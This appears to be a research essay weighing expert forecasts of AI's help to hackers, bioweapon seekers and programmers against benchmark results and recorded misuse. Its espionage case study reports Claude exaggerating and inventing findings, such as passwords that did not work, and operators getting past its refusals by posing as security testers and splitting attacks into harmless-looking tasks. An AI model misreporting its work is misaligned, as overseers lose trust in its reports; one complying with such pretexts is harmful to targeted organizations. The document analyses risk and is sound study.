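Halstead and Righetti's best evidence is what attackers did after a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. The exploits came out in April 2017, and within two months attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya, which suggests that a lack of such exploits had been holding them back. Halstead and Righetti add that individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder, so many people were evidently willing to do it when they could.

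The surveyed experts and superforecasters agreed that developing elite exploits is much harder than the other tasks involved, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. But they had first read an early version of the report, which presumably argued this, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answer from people who had not seen the argument.

### What the worm survey asked

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in several waves between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each. Respondents estimated the risk in 2026 under two scenarios. In the first, AI did not improve further. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full time for three months, to develop elite exploits. Respondents were to assume that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could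 download them.

In the second situation, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti also built a model from separate estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the damage. In that model, expected annual damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

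The respondents' baseline was fairly pessimistic. If damage rose at most fivefold to at least $10 billion a year, the baseline was at least $2 billion a year. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or about $1.2 billion a year when spread over 2017 to 2025. The respondents could still be right, because a small chance of a $100 billion worm would raise expected damage considerably even if no such worm appeared in those nine years.

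Respondents agreed far more about the overall size of the risk than about its components. They differed widely on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already were. People with opposite views on these points can reach the same overall estimate, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the estimate is right.

The survey also asked when AI would give hackers this much help. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

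### Results on AISI's hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models on hacking since 2023. Its hardest exercises are meant for experts, and no model could complete one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Since the two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than four points, differences of a few points between models mean little.

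AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete an entire attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete both ranges.

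| Range | Model | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges were easy in some respects, because the model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

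Zero Energy partly answers that question. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately add a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

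AISI's staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it to last much longer. AISI had already raised its estimate of how fast models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate implies tasks nearly three times as long, and the second almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed even the faster trend.

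AISI describes these trends as summaries of past results, not predictions, so scoring them as forecasts would be unfair. They do show that even people with the newest test results could be well behind within a few months. AISI has also run into the same problem as SaferAI, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's collection on every attempt, and the collection can no longer measure the limits of such a model.

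Models still fail at harder work on real systems. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, sets challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for the model of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, all at least twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, which Irregular calls "elite" (the worm report defines the term differently). GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty don't reliably predict how well a model will do.

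### How far Mythos was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well models develop exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The worm survey's late dates would be easier to excuse if Mythos had been a sudden leap that nobody could have foreseen.

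Someone who had followed the earlier trend would therefore have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, or by May 2027 at the upper end of the interval. The model's early arrival accounts for about seven months of forecasting error. If a Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet the survey's condition, those seven months cannot explain why the median expert said 2031. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that such a model would meet the condition, though they have not studied Mythos Preview's exploits in depth.

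Respondents may have had good reasons for later dates. When they answered, models were strong at finding flaws but weak at developing exploits. A benchmark trend also doesn't show when a model will be able to help a person. Some respondents may have read the condition strictly and allowed years for hackers to learn to use the models. The superforecasters' median was two years earlier than the experts', but with about 20 respondents in total, this is weak evidence about which group is better at such questions.

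### Finding flaws, exploiting them and causing damage

The evidence that Mythos was a leap is much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations, including users of Mythos Preview, made public. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. Without a comparison group that spent as much on an older model, nobody can tell how many of the flaws only Mythos could have found.

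One case suggests that the older tools were already good. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, however, rated it equal to elite human researchers. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

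The experts in the worm report thought that developing exploits was the hardest part for people. Until 2026 it was also harder for models than finding flaws, so the experts appear to have been right that this step was difficult. They appear to have been wrong about how long it would stay difficult, because Mythos clearly improved on earlier models at developing exploits.

The respondents did not expect damage to rise in proportion to the number of hackers who could develop an elite exploit. If, for illustration, 1% of moderately skilled hackers could do so unaided and AI raised that to 25%, the number of capable hackers in this group would grow 25-fold. Even from a baseline of 5%, it would grow fivefold. Yet the median respondent expected the chance of a $10 billion worm only to triple. That is reasonable if much of the existing risk comes from states that already have the skill, and if most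 hackers who gain it have no wish to release a worm.

Defenders also benefit from this ability, because a model that exploits a suspected flaw proves that the flaw is real. This saves people from checking false alarms and shows them what to fix first. Software makers fixed flaws at record rates in 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November UK officials had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Later that month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers were using already familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so they had not needed the step that the worm report calls the bottleneck.

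None of this refutes the damage estimates, which assumed that anyone could download a model that gives this help. For most of 2026, the best hacking models were available only with safeguards or to selected users. Even if anyone could have downloaded such a model all year, a year without a $10 billion worm would be likely under most plausible estimates.

### Whether the survey's condition has arrived

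Halstead and Righetti wrote that their condition had not been met, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. That reason became weaker in November 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lets anyone download and modify the model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, which is slightly better than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defenses than the early ones, though neither completed AISI's hardest range.

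In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but cautioned that they might not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro repeated those jumps within about four months.

One policy in the worm survey was to let trusted defenders use a model for four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was enough. In practice, defenders had about seven months between Anthropic's first offer of Mythos Preview to selected organizations and the release of Kimi's weights, and the survey has no estimate for a gap that long.

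Stronger models are already in use behind safeguards. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability is by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and developing working exploits for them without human help. This ability is close to the bottleneck in the worm report. OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in August, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its release in November. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with a Critical rating for both models. If downloadable models remain four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027.

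Even that would not strictly meet the survey's condition, which requires a study of people, because AISI and Irregular tested models working alone. To check the condition directly, researchers would have to give moderately skilled hackers a model for three months and count how many developed an elite exploit. With 40 hackers, that would take ten years of full-time work in total, and the researchers would have to keep any resulting exploits secret because they would be dangerous. A model that develops such exploits by itself would make much of this unnecessary, because a hacker would need little skill to ask for one. The forecast dates of 2029 and 2031 could then turn out to be years too late even if nobody runs the study that defines them.

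## Expert estimates against recorded misuse

Spies and criminals already use AI models in real attacks, and AI companies publish accounts of some of the cases they find. These accounts cover people who intend harm and attack real targets, which trials and benchmarks cannot do. They can show which steps of an attack AI performs, and one good case can refute an expert's view that AI could not perform a step. But they rarely show what the attackers would have achieved without AI, so they are a poor guide to uplift.

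### What the records leave out

Each company sees only its own users, and no company sees someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer. Anthropic (2026) analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so an attacker skilled enough to avoid both would not be among them.

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware and other attack tools. This was the most common use, but it may also be the easiest for automated filters to recognize. Its popularity also doesn't show that it was effective.

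Published case studies are even more selective. In an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic said the cases it published in September 2026 "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. The number of such cases is therefore a poor measure of how common misuse is.

In 2026, AI models also broke into real computer systems during security tests. No attacker directed the models, so these incidents are evidence about what models can do and how carefully developers test them, not about how people misuse them.

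### A largely automated espionage campaign

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group, and it confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of the targets.

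| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave the initial instructions |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved access to sensitive systems |
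| Stealing data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Used the records to hand work over |

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. For example, choosing a target takes a person very little time, but a successful attack is useful to a spy only if the target is the right one.

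Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It is hard to judge how much AI helped this group. Anthropic writes that automation let the group operate on a scale usually associated with state campaigns, but the group was well resourced and had state backing, so it might have broken into the same organizations with a larger staff. Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. That is plausible, but a case involving a state-sponsored group cannot confirm it.

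### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop (2026) highlights three of them: a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, an operation run by Chinese undergraduates to produce exploits, and data breaches by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters.

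CyberScoop summarizes the findings as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The range of attackers partly supports this. But a company that selects its most striking cases will tend to include the students and lone criminals who did unusually well and leave out the many who failed.

The undergraduates are the closest match to the moderately skilled hackers in the worm survey. Their case shows that people without long careers in security now attempt this kind of work with AI. But nobody knows how many similar students tried and failed, so the case can't establish whether the survey's condition has been met.

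### The steps AI performed and the steps experts expected

The experts in SaferAI's pilot estimated that the best models of the time would add five to ten percentage points to the chance of success at one step of an attack, creating malicious software and getting it to work inside a company. The popularity of malware writing among the banned accounts suggests that attackers do want help with this step, but it doesn't test the estimate. The espionage campaign doesn't test it either. Its handful of successes in about 30 attempts came from whole attacks by a much stronger group, and there was no comparison group working without AI.

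The clearest gain in the espionage campaign was in labor, because Claude did most of the work in parallel and a few people could attack many organizations at once. In SaferAI's larger model of a ransom attack, a gain like this would mostly increase the number of attempts by each group rather than the chance of success at each step. Estimates that cover only the chance of success would miss it. The Google researchers came closer to measuring what changed when they asked how many days and how much money each phase of an attack takes.

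The espionage group made considerable progress without the elite exploits that experts in the worm survey considered the hardest part of an attack. Claude wrote attack code for the flaws it found, but the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools and did little advanced exploit development. The case shows that the bottleneck for a worm does not limit every serious attack. This is consistent with the experts' view of worms, because a spy who wants data from a few organizations does not need an exploit that spreads by itself.

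Anthropic concludes from the 832 accounts it banned that what now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers is the ability to coordinate AI through the parts of an attack, rather than technical skill. This partly supports both the participants in SaferAI's pilot who expected models to make up for criminals' limited skill and those who doubted that many criminals could use the models well. But Anthropic set its own criteria for which accounts were high-risk, and the finding depends partly on them.

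### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

Total losses are a cruder measure than case studies, but they include damage by attackers whom no AI company has caught. Victims reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. In May and June 2026, experts forecast this annual figure for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

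| Year | Median forecast, slow AI progress | Median forecast, rapid AI progress | If 2022–2025 growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The last column extrapolates from the growth in losses between 2022 and 2025, which was about 27% a year. At that rate, losses would reach $87 billion in 2031. The median expert expected less than that even with rapid AI progress, although experts also gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in that case. In their forecasts for 2031, the experts assumed that growth would slow. It may well do so, but the assumption is easy to overlook when the headline result is that rapid progress would make losses 52% higher.

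These forecasts will be easier to check than forecasts of disasters, because the FBI publishes a new total every year. But the total will be hard to interpret, because it does not separate crimes that used AI from the rest and can rise because more victims report their losses. The two forecasts for 2026 also depend on how AI progresses until 2030, so nobody can yet know which of them applies.

Respondents expected the increase to come mainly from deception, such as faked voices, faked videos and personalized messages, rather than from breaking into systems. If they are right, total reported losses will be a poor measure of the hacking abilities that benchmarks such as Cybench test. Espionage also barely affects the total, because governments that lose secrets do not usually report a financial loss.

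### Biological misuse on record in late 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is also the main public record of biological misuse. The Associated Press story carried by WDBO describes the company blocking research that could have led to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* makes the stronger claim that scientific researchers used the models to develop such weapons. It calls the 154-page report the AI industry's first known admission that AI misuse and biological weapons development overlap.

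Much legitimate research could also help someone make a weapon, and a scientist who does it may intend no harm. The public record includes attempted work that a company judged dangerous and stopped, but no biological attack carried out with AI's help.

The fact that the users were researchers is only weak evidence for the argument that AI will help trained people before it helps novices. Researchers probably ask far more advanced biology questions than anyone else, so a company's filters have more of their questions to catch.

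Anthropic has since strengthened its safeguards against biological research that could be used for weapons. If these safeguards work, the record will contain little misuse of this kind whether or not the models could have helped, so it can't be used to test estimates of what models would do without safeguards.

### What quiet years can show

The two estimates of yearly epidemic risk from the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey are 0.3% and 1.5%. If the yearly risk *p* stays the same, the chance of *n* years without an epidemic is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

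| Yearly risk | No epidemic in 2 years | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.4% | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| 1.5% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 47.0% |

Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 49.4% chance of being right after two years without an epidemic. It would take about 190 such years to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher one. A single epidemic would make the higher estimate five times as likely as the lower one, which is as much evidence as 133 years without an epidemic provide in the other direction. Both estimates are for 2028, so strictly speaking, earlier years do not test them.

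Attempts should be more common than epidemics, so a full record of attempts would be more informative, but none exists. Righetti points out that foiled or abandoned plots may never enter a public database, and that US state and local police have no general duty to report them. He found about eight public incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. If they are right, the public record captures less than a thirtieth of these cases.

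Laboratories can also go unnoticed. Officials discovered an illegal one in Reedley, California, because of a building violation, and had not known that anyone was doing biology there.

### Surveys whose deadlines have passed

Worries about biological attacks are much older than chatbots, and some early forecasts can now be compared with events. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, a US senator, sent questions to 132 specialists in weapons and national security, and 85 replied. As Lugar (2005) reported in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, they gave these chances of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths:

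| Period | Median | Average | Chance of no attack, using the median | Using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 19.7% | 90% | 80.3% |
| 10 years | 20% | 32.6% | 80% | 67.4% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks in the survey had occurred since 2005. They judge the experts' predictions to be poor.

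For biological attacks, that verdict is too harsh. The median expert put the odds at four to one that ten years would pass without an attack. Even if the risk had stayed at the median five-year estimate until 2024, the chance of 19 years without an attack would have been about 67%. The absence of attacks is strong evidence only against the most extreme answers, such as those of the four respondents who put the ten-year risk at 97% or more.

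Combining all four kinds of attack gives a somewhat better test. Lugar wrote that the answers implied a combined risk of as much as 70% over ten years. That leaves a 30% chance of what happened, so the outcome is only weak evidence against the panel's estimates.

The best evidence that the panel was too pessimistic is its forecast of how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median forecast was four within ten years, and only eight of the 77 who answered said fewer than two. By 2015 only North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, had acquired them. A forecast of a number is more informative than a forecast of whether a single event will happen, because it can show how far off the panel was.

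Booker and colleagues' criticisms of the survey's methods are more convincing than their verdict on its accuracy. Lugar and his staff chose people they knew and respected, and did not ask them for ranges or reasons. Answers also clustered around 50%. For a biological attack within ten years, about 14% of respondents gave a figure in the fifties, compared with 4% in the sixties. Some respondents may have used 50% to mean "I don't know" rather than an even chance, which would have raised the average. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most later documents citing it omitted the warning.

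A US commission made a bolder forecast in 2008, when it said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). It added the condition "unless the world community acts decisively", so its defenders can say that the warning worked. The forecast was also worded so loosely that a small poisoning might count as fulfilling it. It covers some of the same quiet years as Lugar's survey, so its failure is not separate evidence that experts exaggerate.

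*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed bioweapons experts because judgments about the security risks of biological research depend on how likely an attack is. No major biological terrorist attack has occurred in the decade since, but this too is a single outcome. Even an expert who put the ten-year risk at 50% would have given equal odds to no attack.

### From novices' ability to epidemic risk

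Because there have been so few events, the estimated effect of AI on epidemic risk depends on a model of how attacks happen. Righetti's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI multiplies six numbers: how many people have the education and money to try, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share of those would also overcome practical obstacles such as detection, what share would try in a given year, how often a release would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

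A trial like Active Site's can inform only the second number. Righetti's main AI scenario begins with an imagined trial in which the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus rises by ten percentage points. He then assumes that AI also helps other groups and that more people try. Multiplying his central estimates and adding his changes one at a time shows how much each change contributes.

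| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (no AI help) | 0.16% |
| Graduates' success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Success also doubles among biology doctorate holders and rises tenfold among everyone else | 0.69% |
| People without doctorates also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The totals differ slightly from Righetti's published 0.15% and 1.05%, which come from simulations over ranges of values. The trial result accounts for only about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the assumption that more people would try. This assumption is reasonable, since people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at, but no trial supports it.

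Researchers cannot test that assumption by experiment, because they cannot make volunteers want to cause an epidemic. Persistence is almost as hard to study. Righetti assumes that of the attackers who would spend a month on the work, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, so their attendance is weak evidence of how long attackers would persist. Researchers also cannot release a virus to find out whether it spreads.

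Estimates based on historical cases differ widely on how many people would try to obtain biological weapons. Known attempts suggest a rate of about 0.01 a year per million science and engineering graduates, while a comparison with plots to kill US presidents suggests about 0.1 per million people. Righetti settled on 0.03 per million for these graduates and 0.3 per million for doctorate holders.

The scarcity of recorded attacks does help to rule out very high estimates. Some survey answers implied as many as 100 attempts a year per million people with doctorates. Combined with Righetti's other estimates, that rate would mean 15 attempts a year among 150,000 people and an epidemic every two or three years, which has not happened.

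Righetti's figure for how often a release would cause an epidemic is the hardest for outsiders to check, because he relies heavily on private conversations with experts and withholds details that could help an attacker. He multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads, then rounds the result from 16% up to 20%.

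Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and estimated the risk themselves. Their median was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, fairly close to Righetti's figures. But they had seen his numbers first, so their agreement is weaker support for his estimates. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 12.75% a year, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI.

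## Forecasts of AI's effect on programmers and of AI progress in general

Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists at troubleshooting, and they greatly overestimated how many novices AI would help to finish Active Site's laboratory tasks. These errors could be specific to biology and hacking, where researchers usually have to study a harmless substitute for the real task. Programming is a useful comparison because researchers can observe people doing their ordinary work. METR ran a trial of this kind in 2025 and collected forecasts of the result.

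### How the programming trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They worked on mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code and had contributed to them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

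Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools they liked or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

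METR randomized tasks instead of people, so it could compare each developer's work with and without AI and needed far fewer participants than Active Site did. But its 16 developers knew their projects unusually well, so they were not a representative sample of programmers.

### Forecasts and result

| Source | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
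| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The economists and machine learning experts had detailed information about the trial's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. Becker and colleagues also offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

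The evidence that people overestimated AI is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed the developers down. The interval only just excludes zero, so the true slowdown could be negligible. But even if it was only 2%, the developers' forecast was too optimistic by 26 percentage points and the experts' forecasts by about 40. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, so few people finished that the forecast ratios were still compatible with the result.

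The developers could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how much AI would change the time they took. Their predicted times had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks done without AI, and 0.64 for tasks done with it. The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial, by contrast, had mainly misjudged how well participants would do without AI.

The developers hardly changed their minds after the trial and still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A scientist or hacker who says that AI made them much faster could be just as mistaken, so such accounts are weak evidence of uplift.

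Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The models were also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions) and did not use the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. The trial was too small to test these explanations properly.

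The developers' optimism may also have misled the outside experts. Having the option to use AI can slow developers down if they can't tell when it will help, and these developers apparently couldn't. The experts may have assumed that the option could not slow developers down because they could always decline to use it.

Earlier studies also gave the experts good reason to expect AI to save time. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, developers using it completed a standard, self-contained task 56% faster. They underestimated this gain, putting it at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The paper attributes the contrast with METR's trial to the complexity of the tasks.

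Complexity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimated AI's benefits on simple tasks. In the study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without help, and a separate sample did the tasks.

### Why the 19% slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

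Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers left out the tasks where AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the six with the smaller saving, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully they randomize.

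Some developers also refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some of those who did take part ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while waiting for one, and could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR therefore treats its new figures as very weak evidence of how much the time saving has grown. It still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

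The developers' original forecast of a 24% time saving was wrong for the tools they were using in early 2025, but it is well inside the later interval for the returning developers, so it may have been roughly right for the end of the year. Trial results can go out of date as quickly as benchmark scores, so a forecast of how much AI helps people should specify a date and the models it covers.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also randomly assign people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI, as Active Site did. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but those least willing to work without AI would be even more likely to decline to take part. In May, METR (2026) described surveys as a cheap complement to other evidence, but warned that people struggle to answer complex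 quantitative questions accurately.

### Forecasts of AI progress from 2022

Forecasts of what AI can do have tended to be wrong in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those 38 concern AI, and for each the institute calculated the probability that forecasters had given to the actual outcome.

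| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Someone who underestimates language models in general will probably be wrong on all four forecasts, so these errors are not independent.

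Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected that by 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper than it was, and that machines would be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air. The specialists' median forecast for carbon removal was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

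The specialists therefore predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Virologists also gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for Active Site's trial, where the results were low. Specialists may expect more to happen in their own fields. If so, their better record on AI is only weak evidence that they understood it better.

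Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' estimates of long-term risks.

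### Todd's review of forecasts since 2025

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own for a panel he joined in August 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

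| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
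| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist was even further off. The mathematics forecast was off by nearly 28 years, far more than the virology forecasts. The AI researchers answered in December 2024, so even people who build these systems can badly misjudge what the systems will soon do.

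Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the slower and faster trends. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

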